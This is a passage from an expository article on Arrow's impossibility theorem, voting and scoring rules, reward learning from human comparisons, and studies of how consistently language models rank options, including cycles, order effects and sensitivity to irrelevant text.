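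That second failure is hardly a fault. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that when a rule compares two options, Arrow's condition bars it from using information about other options or about how strong a preference is. A decision aid has good reason to ignore other options, but an authority would surely want to know whether A serves 10,000 more people than B or 30,000 more.

The theorem also doesn't show how often a rule will violate its conditions. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the order of the remaining candidates changes when one drops out, using ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. It compared five rules, including the transferable vote that Scotland uses. The Borda count was the most stable, even though it fails Arrow's independence condition.

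### Cycles on a benchmark

Language models are themselves options that people rank on several criteria. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied results from MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, for 23 models that are now old. The results include each model's accuracy, the time it took and the length of its output. Treating each metric as a voter, they found this cycle on the subject of formal logic:

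| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and output length.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count. For each subject, they checked every trio of 22 models on every trio of six metrics, which gives about 30,000 combinations.

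A Borda count always produces a ranking, so it avoids cycles, but adding an option can reverse the order of two others. The researchers took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original models changed places. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third until Llama 2 was added, then fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on time without affecting GPT-3.5's place.

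### Why a shared line removes the cycles

Cycles cannot occur if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line where each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, three bears are choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama likes it as cold as possible, and Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold.

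Majority voting can't produce a cycle here because none of the bears ranks warm last. Any bear who prefers cold to warm must rank hot last, and so must also prefer cold to hot. If a majority prefers cold to warm, then a majority also prefers cold to hot, so the majority for hot over cold that would complete a cycle can't exist. The same argument works from the hot end of the line, and for any three options on a longer line. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, majority voting always gives a proper ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who here is Baby.

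In the formal logic results, each of the three models is worst on one metric, so none of them can go in the middle of the line. In the human ageing results, one version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 has the shortest outputs and is second on the other two metrics. With the GPT-4 version that has the shortest outputs in the middle, the rankings are single-peaked, and it beats each rival on two of the three metrics.

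To see how common this is, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them (41 percent), the rankings were single-peaked on every subject. Settings that used only accuracy metrics raised this share considerably. These metrics are slightly different ways of counting right answers, and in 411 of the 415 settings the rankings were single-peaked on every subject. When the set included time or length, 33 percent were. Small sets also pass easily, since random rankings of three models on three metrics are single-peaked 78 percent of the time.

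Majority voting can also work without single-peaked rankings. It gave a transitive result in 94 percent of all combinations of setting and subject, but in 81 percent when the criteria were one accuracy metric, time and length. In another collection, comparing seven machine learning methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time, none of 80 datasets had single-peaked rankings, and majority voting gave a transitive result for only 40. Cycles therefore seem uncommon when the criteria measure much the same thing and fairly common when they conflict, which is when people most need help.

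The engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 1999 that design problems mostly avoid the theorem, because for nearly every requirement less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, responds with an example of four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power. They rank a, b, c, d by weight, c, b, d, a by power for their weight, and d, a, b, c by cost. Each criterion is as simple as Scott and Antonsson say, but a beats b on two of the three, b beats d on two, and d beats a on two, so majority comparison produces a cycle. To avoid the theorem this way, the criteria have to be single-peaked along the same ordering of the designs, which a simple scale for each criterion doesn't guarantee.

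When a cycle appears, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one option still beats all the others. If none does, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of the 80 datasets, 40 had no transitive result. Of those 40, 21 still had an overall winner, and 18 of the other 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full list. A reviewer would learn more from such a shortlist than from an arbitrary order of the same options.

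### Whether the theorem covers a scoring tool

Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies fully to choices among engineering designs. On Gaertner's account, Franssen held that combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes. The theorem would then apply to a single engineer who weighs several criteria as well as to a team whose members disagree. Franssen acknowledged that criteria seldom count equally, whereas voters usually do. But a rule can count an important criterion several times, and Arrow's conditions do not require equal treatment.

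The philosopher Susan Hurley had made a deeper objection in the 1980s, about moral values. A person might have any preferences, but a moral criterion allows only one ranking of a given set of options, so it seems pointless to demand a rule that works for every possible ranking. This is a good objection when the scores are already known, but it is weaker when people must choose the rule first. Before the surveyor reports, the clinic sites might rank in any order on building condition, and the authority would want a rule that works for any of them.

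Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, restate the theorem for criteria and argue that the two sides often make different assumptions about the available information. Arrow allowed a rule to use only the order of the options. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who said that Franssen had misinterpreted the theorem, assumed numerical preferences that can be added together. According to Jacobs and colleagues, both sides can be right, because the result depends on how well people can measure each criterion and whether they can compare one criterion with another.

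| What the figures for each criterion tell us | Criteria not comparable | Criteria comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Impossible | Possible |
| Order and relative size of differences, as with degrees Celsius | Impossible | Possible |
| Ratios too, as with kilograms | Impossible, unless no figure is negative | Possible |

"Possible" means that some rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to the richer information. The middle row reflects a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen replaced each person's ranking with a numerical utility for each option, and found that the impossibility remains if the numbers can't be compared between people. Knowing how much Peter would gain and Paul would lose does not help anyone decide between them if the two amounts have no common measure.

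### Marking the building out of 20

The same thing happens with clinic sites. Suppose the authority adds up each site's raw figures, with reach in tens of thousands of residents and building condition out of 10. If the surveyor then marks the same buildings out of 20, every building score doubles.

| Rule | Site A | Site B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, building out of 10 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 6 = 11 | A |
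| Sum, building out of 20 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 5 + 12 = 17 | B |
| Product, building out of 10 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 5 × 6 = 30 | A |
| Product, building out of 20 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 5 × 12 = 60 | A |

Doubling the marks makes B the winner, even though the buildings and everyone's opinions of them stay the same. In the first sum, one original building point counts as much as 10,000 residents. After the doubling, it counts as much as 20,000, and B wins whenever an original point is worth more than 15,000. A sum therefore makes sense only if somebody can justify the exchange rate between its parts.

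Products keep their order under any change of units, the exception in the bottom row of the previous table, but they require a meaningful zero. If a building that scores 2 is unusable and the authority resets that score to zero, the products become 8 × 2 = 16 and 5 × 4 = 20, and B leads. Multiplying also sets its own exchange rates between criteria, as in the Human Development Index. With the original scores, a small improvement to A's building is worth 20,000 residents per point, and one to B's building only about 8,000.

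Min-max scaling gives the same ranking whether the marks are out of 10 or 20, but Jacobs and colleagues note that such rescaling only moves the problem of comparison into the rescaling. In the clinic ranking, site C determined the exchange rate between the criteria.

Trade-off questions can supply the missing information, because they ask people to compare whole sites. If the authority decides after careful thought that a building point is worth 20,000 residents, it can add up the scores, and Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent this. The sum still breaks the theorem's independence condition, but only because it takes account of the size of each difference, as the authority wants.

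Jacobs and colleagues think it would be "very exceptional" for all the criteria in a real engineering design to be comparable. Some criteria, such as a product's strength, can be traded only within limits, and some people refuse on principle to trade safety or other moral values at all. So although they explain how Franssen's opponents could be right, they end up closer to Franssen's view. But to choose between A and B, the authority needs only an answer to the question about 15,000 residents, not a complete system of exchange rates.

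Comparing only levels is less demanding. The authority might grade site A "good" for reach and "poor" for its building, and site B "fair" for both. A rule that ranks sites by their worst grade would choose B without any exchange rate between reach and building. With an odd number of judges, ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his framework had left grading out. But "poor" has to mean the same thing for every criterion and judge. If one judge's "poor" is another's "fair", a closely related impossibility result applies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

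### Scores learned from many people's comparisons

AI developers face Arrow's original problem when they combine the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and software learns a score for each answer, called a reward. The chatbot then learns to give answers with high rewards. The usual way to learn the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

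P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r(a) is the reward of answer a. The higher a's reward is compared with b's, the more likely people are to prefer a.

The model treats disagreement as random noise around one shared set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people really do want different things, the model ranks the answers as a Borda count would. The reason is fairly simple. Fitting adjusts the rewards until, for every answer a,

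Σ P(a beats b) = Σ p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of people who actually prefer a to b, and both sums run over all the other answers. In other words, each answer's predicted wins match its real ones. An answer with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the order of the rewards must be the order of the average win rates. Ranking by average win rate is the same as a Borda count, because an option's place in a voter's ranking depends on how many others it beats. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up, that there is unlimited data and that the software can give each answer any reward. Real training only approximates this.

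Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A majority puts blue first, so it beats each rival by three votes to two. But with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences produces scores implying that about 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. Without green as an option, blue would have won.

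An experiment with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, confirmed this using 2,048 artificial comparisons. After standard RLHF, the model nearly always answered "blue" when the data covered two colours and "red" when they covered three.

There is a case for choosing red, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Bouyssou and colleagues give a more extreme example in which 51 of 100 voters put a candidate first, the other 49 put that candidate last, and everyone has the same second choice. Majority rule picks the divisive candidate, whereas a Borda count picks everyone's second choice. But a Borda count measures how much people dislike an option by how many others they rank above it, and that number depends on which other options are on the list.

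A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), many developers reduce several people's judgments of the same pair to a single label by majority vote. Developers who see this as removing noise are also choosing one voting rule over another, because a 3–2 split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous vote. In the colour example, blue would win both of its contests outright and come first.

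### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

Because an option's win rate is an average over the whole list, adding a near-copy of one option can shift the win rates of the others. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer blue to red, 80 percent prefer red to green, and 65 percent prefer blue to green. Blue's average win rate is 62.5 percent and red's is 60 percent. Now add a second green that people can barely tell from the first. Red beats green by more than blue does, and that contest counts twice, so red's average rises to 66.7 percent and passes blue's, which rises to only 63.3 percent.

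*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies this problem for chatbots. Software can easily merge exact duplicates, but two answers from a language model are more likely to differ by a synonym or a turn of phrase. The standard Bradley-Terry method is not robust to such near-copies. Weighting the comparisons so that similar answers don't count as separate evidence makes it robust, provided people's preferences change only gradually as the wording changes. Someone must still decide how to measure similarity, since two medical answers that differ by one word could recommend different doses.

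Another problem arises when the software is restricted in the rewards it can give each answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They assumed that each person also judges answers by a weighted sum, with their own weights. Even so, the Bradley-Terry model can rank b above a when everyone prefers a, which breaks the Pareto condition. It can also fail to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some set of weights would produce one.

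*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how the counterexample works. Two of the answers differ by a tiny amount, and everyone prefers the same one. Their rewards must therefore be almost equal, so the model gets almost no penalty for putting them in the wrong order. The same weights also have to fit other pairs, on which people disagree and the differences are large. The weights that fit those pairs best can put the two similar answers in the wrong order.

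Averaging people's weights could never do this, because if everyone's weights favour a over b, so does their average. But comparisons don't reveal those weights directly, and averaging them requires a common scale for different people's preferences, which is Sen's problem again.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the Bradley-Terry model on artificial and real data. How much harm the failures do in practice is unclear. The proof shows that they can happen, but in its example the unanimous preference is between two nearly identical answers. The proof also holds the reward model's features fixed, while modern reward models learn them during training. With unrestricted rewards, the Bradley-Terry model respects unanimous preferences, as a Borda count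 does.

### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a rule that gives each option a probability. The rule uses a "maximal lottery", a set of probabilities that no other set can beat in a vote. If one option is drawn at random using the maximal lottery and another using any other set, then on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second. An option that beats every other by majority gets a probability of 1. In Condorcet's cycle, each option gets one third. Adding near-copies of an option doesn't affect the other options' probabilities, and the rule satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that allow for chance.

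The idea suits a chatbot, which answers the same question many times. Some training methods already approximate a maximal lottery, including Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people would prefer to those of any competing model. In the colour experiments, a method of this kind made Gemma answer "blue" whether or not green was on the list. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas standard RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily. These were toy problems with a single question and artificial voters. A health authority would find it hard to defend choosing a clinic site by lot, except perhaps to break a tie.

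A maximal lottery also does not share out the answers in proportion to support. Blue gets every answer in the colour example, although two of the five people prefer red. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. If these users are 80 percent of the total, the Bradley-Terry model and a maximal lottery both favour leaving the grant out. Yet if the information were worth ten times as much to a poorer student as its absence is to a richer one, including it would do more good on average. The comparisons record only which answer each student preferred, so no voting rule can account for that difference in value.

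## How consistently language models rank options

Anyone can inspect the formulas for the voting and scoring rules discussed so far. A chatbot that ranks the three clinic sites directly provides no such formula, but the health authority can check its consistency by asking again with changes that shouldn't matter. In such tests, stronger models generally produce fewer cycles and depend less on the order of the options. However, they seem no less sensitive to irrelevant text, and the most consistent models aren't always the closest to people's judgments.

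### Scores, pairs and whole lists

A model can score each option separately, compare the options two at a time, or order the whole list in one answer. Ranking 500 patients takes 500 scores, 124,750 comparisons or one very long answer. Scores always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties. Comparisons need an aggregation rule, and they may contain cycles. A whole list can't contain a cycle, so the absence of cycles in a list is not evidence that the model is consistent.

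These methods can give conflicting results for the same options. A model might rate sites A and B 4 out of 5 each, choose B when it compares the two, and put A first when it ranks them with a third site.

Coarse scales cause some of the disagreement. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with pairwise choices for about 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods conflicted on 23.3 percent of pairs. These conflicts include pairs where the model gave both answers the same score but still chose a winner, and such ties happen easily on a 5-point scale. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and gives another a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 3. Both answers may get a 4, although their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6. When Wang and colleagues used a 100-point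 scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, conflicts fell to 14.9 percent.

A model's choices between pairs of options can also disagree with its choice from the full list. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested Laya, a small open model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Laya sorted messages, such as support tickets and staff requests, into categories. On lists of 12 or 24 options, the correct option beat every rival in separate pairwise questions about as often as it came first on the full list (within 4.7 percentage points). But in 22 to 38 percent of the full-list errors, the correct option had won every pairwise question, so the model made those errors only when it saw all the options together.

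### Cycles when the options are people

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested three small language models on decisions about who should get help first. They used records of people seeking homeless services in St. Louis, including 698 families, and of 500 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The models compared two households or two patients at a time and chose which household was more vulnerable or which patient should be seen first. The researchers sampled 40 percent of the pairs to limit the number of requests, combined the answers into a ranking, then repeated the process with a new sample.

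They measured cycles with a coefficient that the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

Here T is the number of trios that form a cycle and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible for a list of that length. Counting them doesn't require knowing the correct ranking. A trio without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two, so when a judge has compared every pair,

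T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2)

where n is the number of options, sᵢ is the number of options that option i beats, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would turn about a quarter of all trios into cycles, giving a ζ close to 0 on a long list. A judge with no cycles scores 1.

The table converts the study's coefficients into percentages for two of its four groups.

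| Model | Families: trios in a cycle | Families: pairs in the same order in both runs | Emergency patients: trios in a cycle | Emergency patients: pairs in the same order in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 94.0% | 2.5% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 4.6% | 94.2% | 4.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 96.5% | 4.5% | 94.9% |

All three models were far more consistent than chance. Still, 698 families form 243,253 pairs, so about 14,600 pairs changed order between Llama's two runs. Any family near the cut-off for housing could gain or lose a place because of such a change.

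Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen, which produced the most, gave the most repeatable ranking of the families. This can happen because a model can avoid cycles while giving a different ranking each time, or repeat the same cyclic answers every time. Testing only for cycles or only for repeatability could therefore make an unreliable model look good.

Collecting more comparisons made the rankings more repeatable, but the share of trios in cycles stayed about the same. Someone choosing a model can therefore use a trial with 30 cases, which needs 435 comparisons, to estimate how many cycles to expect on the full list. The trial can't detect a model that is consistently biased. It may also miss cases where a model names one person in its formal answer but argues for the other in its explanation. Pokharel and colleagues found such cases and used another language model to work out which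 decision to record.

These three models were small and are now old, and earlier evidence suggests that stronger models produce fewer cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' answers to the same instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were intransitive in 21 to 23 percent of cases, a little below the rate for random choices. GPT-4-Turbo's were intransitive in 4 percent of cases when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5 percent when they were about equally good.

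Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 chatbots once they had averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. Averaging works for chatbots because the model compared each pair on many instructions. With two families seeking housing, however, there is only one comparison to make, and averaging the same model's repeated answers would remove only its random variation.

### Adding options to the list

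Adding Site D reversed the order of A and B by stretching a scale, but an extra option can also affect a language model that uses no explicit scale. The usual test for a model that returns probabilities is whether the odds between two options, P(a)/P(b), stay the same when a third is added.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran this test with 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among labels rather than writing text. They gave it messages such as bank customers' questions, with the correct label and the most plausible wrong one, and then added a third label. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2. Labels that resembled one of the two changed the odds by a factor of about 1.3.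 Both figures account for variation between identical calls.

Most of these changes were too small to alter the model's choice. On the banking questions, its top label changed in 5 to 6 percent of cases after one ordinary label was added, and some of those changes were probably variation between calls. The effect grew with the length of the list. With 255 labels, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of about 2.8.

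The odds between two options should sometimes change when a third is added. In a standard example, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color. If the odds between the car and the red bus stayed fixed, each option would get a probability of one third, so the commuter would become less likely to drive. It makes more sense for the two buses to split the red bus's original probability of one half. Jev came fairly close to this when Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas fixed odds would have lowered it to about 0.49.

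That justification does not apply to unrelated labels, and their effect is hard to correct because its size and direction vary. In Khan and colleagues' test of Laya, longer lists consistently helped the correct option against a fixed rival. In Jev, one added label usually helped the correct answer slightly, but very long lists of irrelevant labels hurt it. A fixed adjustment for list length that worked for Laya would therefore fail for Jev.

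Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label made its scores almost independent of the other labels on the list, but it also picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often, perhaps because seeing the alternatives helps a model notice fine distinctions. A health authority could score each site separately to keep derelict sites from affecting how the others rank, but the model might then be worse at telling similar sites apart.

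Neither study directly measures how a chatbot would rank clinic sites, because Jev and Laya are specialised classifiers and their tasks had correct answers. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-4B, with all the options listed in its prompt, which is closer to giving a chatbot a list of sites. Adding one option typically changed the model's odds by a factor of 2 to 3. Neither study tested a leading chatbot, so they provide no good evidence on whether stronger models resist this effect.

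### The order of presentation

A language model's choice between options can depend more on their order than on their content. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare answers to 194 prompts. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs.

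| Judge | Pairs in which swapping the order changed the winner |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% |

Random variation alone can't explain the two highest rates. If a judge picks the answer it favours with probability p each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50 percent. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q changes its winner with probability

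q² + (1 − q)²

and this approaches 100 percent as q approaches 1. Gemma's rate matches a judge that picks the first answer about 88 percent of the time. For Llama and Qwen, the rates could reflect noise, a milder preference for the first answer, or both.

The usual remedy is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and record a tie when its verdicts differ. This removes the effect of a pure preference for whichever answer comes first, but with these judges it would turn more than half of the comparisons into ties, including some where one answer was clearly better.

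All four families date from 2024, and newer models do much better. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent models as judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict in 11 to 22 percent of comparisons. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones were steadier. The verdict changed 17 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The prompts and answers differed from those in the older study, so the improvement may be smaller or larger than the figures suggest.

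Asking in every order is impractical for longer lists, since 12 options have about 479 million orders. Khan and colleagues averaged Laya's probabilities over up to ten random orders, which raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly distinguishable from chance. Training was more effective at making the answers stable. Across 24 random orders, the released version of Laya changed its answer on 31 percent of messages, compared with 11 percent for a version trained on shuffled options. A version that processed the options in parallel never changed its answer, so designers can completely remove the effect of order, at least for this kind of model.

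### The choice of judge

Two models can each rank options consistently and still produce different rankings. Han and Kim ranked nine chatbots, which form 36 pairs, once from human votes and once from each judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Same verdict in three repeats | Pairs of chatbots ranked differently from human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 6 of 36 |
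| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 6 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 15 of 36 |

Before collecting the verdicts, the researchers predicted that the judges would disagree with people about individual answers but agree with them about the overall ranking. The second part was wrong. Opus was the most consistent judge when the order changed, but the cheaper Haiku came closer to the human ranking. Haiku isn't necessarily the better judge of quality, since voters can be wrong and Opus may detect errors they miss. But a score meant to represent people's views has to match them, and Opus's consistency didn't indicate how closely it would do so.

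Users without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a model from another company. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes gave a clear result. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of these pairs and agreed with the voters on only 7. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left 8 verdicts, of which 7 were right, so the second model removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 pairs undecided. Haiku and Gemini each agreed with the voters on 22 pairs, but checking one against the other didn't catch the remaining error because both got the same pair wrong. Users who see only that two models agree can't tell whether the check removed errors or missed one that both models made.

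Rankings can also be distorted because judges tend to favour answers from related models. In Awuni and colleagues' study, no judge assessed its own answers, but each sometimes assessed answers from another model in its family. On average, an answer received 55.1 percent support from a judge in the same family and 48.3 percent from the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for answer quality, including with human ratings. It shrank considerably when they accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge, so judges may simply favour familiar writing.

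This changed results as well as scores. In 18.5 percent of pairs, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a panel with one judge from each family. Clinic sites aren't related to a language model, but grant applications might be, if some applicants drafted theirs with the model that ranks them.

### Irrelevant text

A decision aid that searches the web or reads long documents takes in a lot of information that is irrelevant to the choice. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, tested how such information affects a model's choices when the right answer is clear. In 24 shopping tasks, a model had to choose the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. The inferior product either failed a requirement or cost more. The researchers then added reviews about packaging, appearance and other features outside the requirements.

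The main test used reviews that praised the inferior product and reviews that criticized the right one, shown separately. On average across five open models, these reviews more than doubled the probability that a model chose the inferior product. The increase was 13.5 percentage points when that product failed a requirement and 8.1 points when it only cost more, so the reviews didn't just sway the models when the products were nearly equal.

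| Product reviewed | Effect of praise on the inferior product's probability | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Right product | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |
| Inferior product | +19.2 points | +17.1 points |

Even criticism of the inferior product made the models more likely to choose it. Their choices depended far more on which product the review discussed than on what it said. If this carries over to other decisions, a planning file that discusses one clinic site at length could lead a model to favour that site, even if most of the comments are complaints.

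Zheng and colleagues tested three leading commercial models only on everyday decisions at work, such as whether to check something once more before going ahead, and not on the shopping test. Without extra text, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious action 41 percent of the time. It did so 1 percent of the time after reading an account of things going badly, and 83 percent after an account of things going well. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 50 percent to about 1 percent after a negative account. The commercial models' choices generally shifted more than those of the five open models. A swing from 1 to 83 percent is large for one short account, but the changes aren't necessarily errors, because the decisions had no correct answer and a careful person might also treat such accounts as weak evidence.

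Switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3-32B didn't help either, and increased the effect of positive accounts by 24 points. Telling the open models to read critically reduced the effect of negative accounts by about 37 percent, but not the effect of positive ones. The instruction also made the models more cautious when there was no extra text, so part of the apparent improvement came from a shift in the baseline.

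Zheng and colleagues suggest gathering information first, then deciding in a separate step that uses only the criteria and the relevant facts. They haven't tested this. The approach resembles the table of options and criteria that MCDA has always started from, and has the same weakness, which is that somebody or something has to decide which facts are relevant.

### Repairing inconsistent judgments

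*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* describes software that automatically changes a language model's conflicting judgments to make them more consistent. The model compares the criteria in pairs, and the software computes the consistency ratio. If the ratio is above 0.15, a looser limit than Saaty's 0.1, the software finds entries that differ greatly from the values the other entries imply. It replaces them with the implied values, keeping these on Saaty's scale, and checks the ratio again. If the comparison matrix still fails, the software discards it and prompts the model for new comparisons.

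But many different matrices are consistent. Suppose the health authority adds rent as a third criterion, and a model judges reach 3 times as important as building condition, building condition 3 times as important as rent, and rent 3 times as important as reach. These judgments form a cycle with a consistency ratio of about 1.15, and AHP would give all three criteria equal weight. Changing any one judgment to the value that the other two imply makes the matrix perfectly consistent.

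| Judgment the software changes | New judgment | Weight of reach | Weight of building condition | Weight of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent against reach | Reach is 9 times as important as rent | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Reach against building condition | Building condition is 9 times as important as reach | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Building condition against rent | Rent is 9 times as important as building condition | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

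Each repair brings the ratio down to 0, and each puts a different criterion first. Every judgment conflicts equally with the other two, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one repair over another. Which repair the software makes could depend on the order in which it checks the entries. A reviewer who saw only the final weights and a ratio of 0 could not tell that the original judgments had conflicted.

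In less extreme cases, one judgment may stand out as a probable mistake, and correcting it is reasonable. But an outlying judgment can also be the only one the authority would endorse. Asking the model for new comparisons doesn't solve this, because the software still keeps whichever set is internally consistent. If the model is supposed to represent the authority, the authority's members should resolve the conflict.

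The paper's experiments can't show whether repaired weights match anyone's values. They used 620 pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was known to be better, and many of the answers were to problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning. AHP with an allowance for uncertainty raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, from 69.8 to 75.4 percent. Both versions of AHP slightly lowered the accuracy of the stronger Qwen3.5-35B, which scored 87.4 percent without AHP on the same 10-point scale. The paper doesn't compare results with and without the repair, so the weaker model's gain may have come from splitting the task into criteria rather than from the repair.

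### People are inconsistent too

Holding language models to a standard of consistency that people don't meet would be unfair. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time on hard pairs of patients. At that rate, a person's two answers to the same question would differ up to 24 percent of the time. That is slightly less consistent than the recent language model judges in Han and Kim's study, which changed their verdicts in 11 to 22 percent of comparisons when the two answers being compared swapped places. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the easy kidney pairs.

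People also disagree with one another. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers trained in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers and gave the same verdict on 66.5 percent. Awuni and colleagues had already excluded a third annotator, partly for agreeing too little with the other two. Where the two agreed, the panel of models matched their verdict 57.1 percent of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 42.1 percent of the time.

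Human votes can also be noisier than a model's verdicts. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25 human votes for each of 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear gap between them. The overall human favourite reliably came out ahead in these samples for 15 pairs, and in samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku for 22 pairs.

For the other failures, the studies offer little human data to compare with the models' results. Rajput and colleagues cite research showing that added options change people's choices too, but they didn't test people on their task. Neither Pokharel and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues included a human comparison group. Caseworkers comparing hundreds of families might produce more cycles than a small language model, and shoppers might be as easily distracted by reviews as the models.

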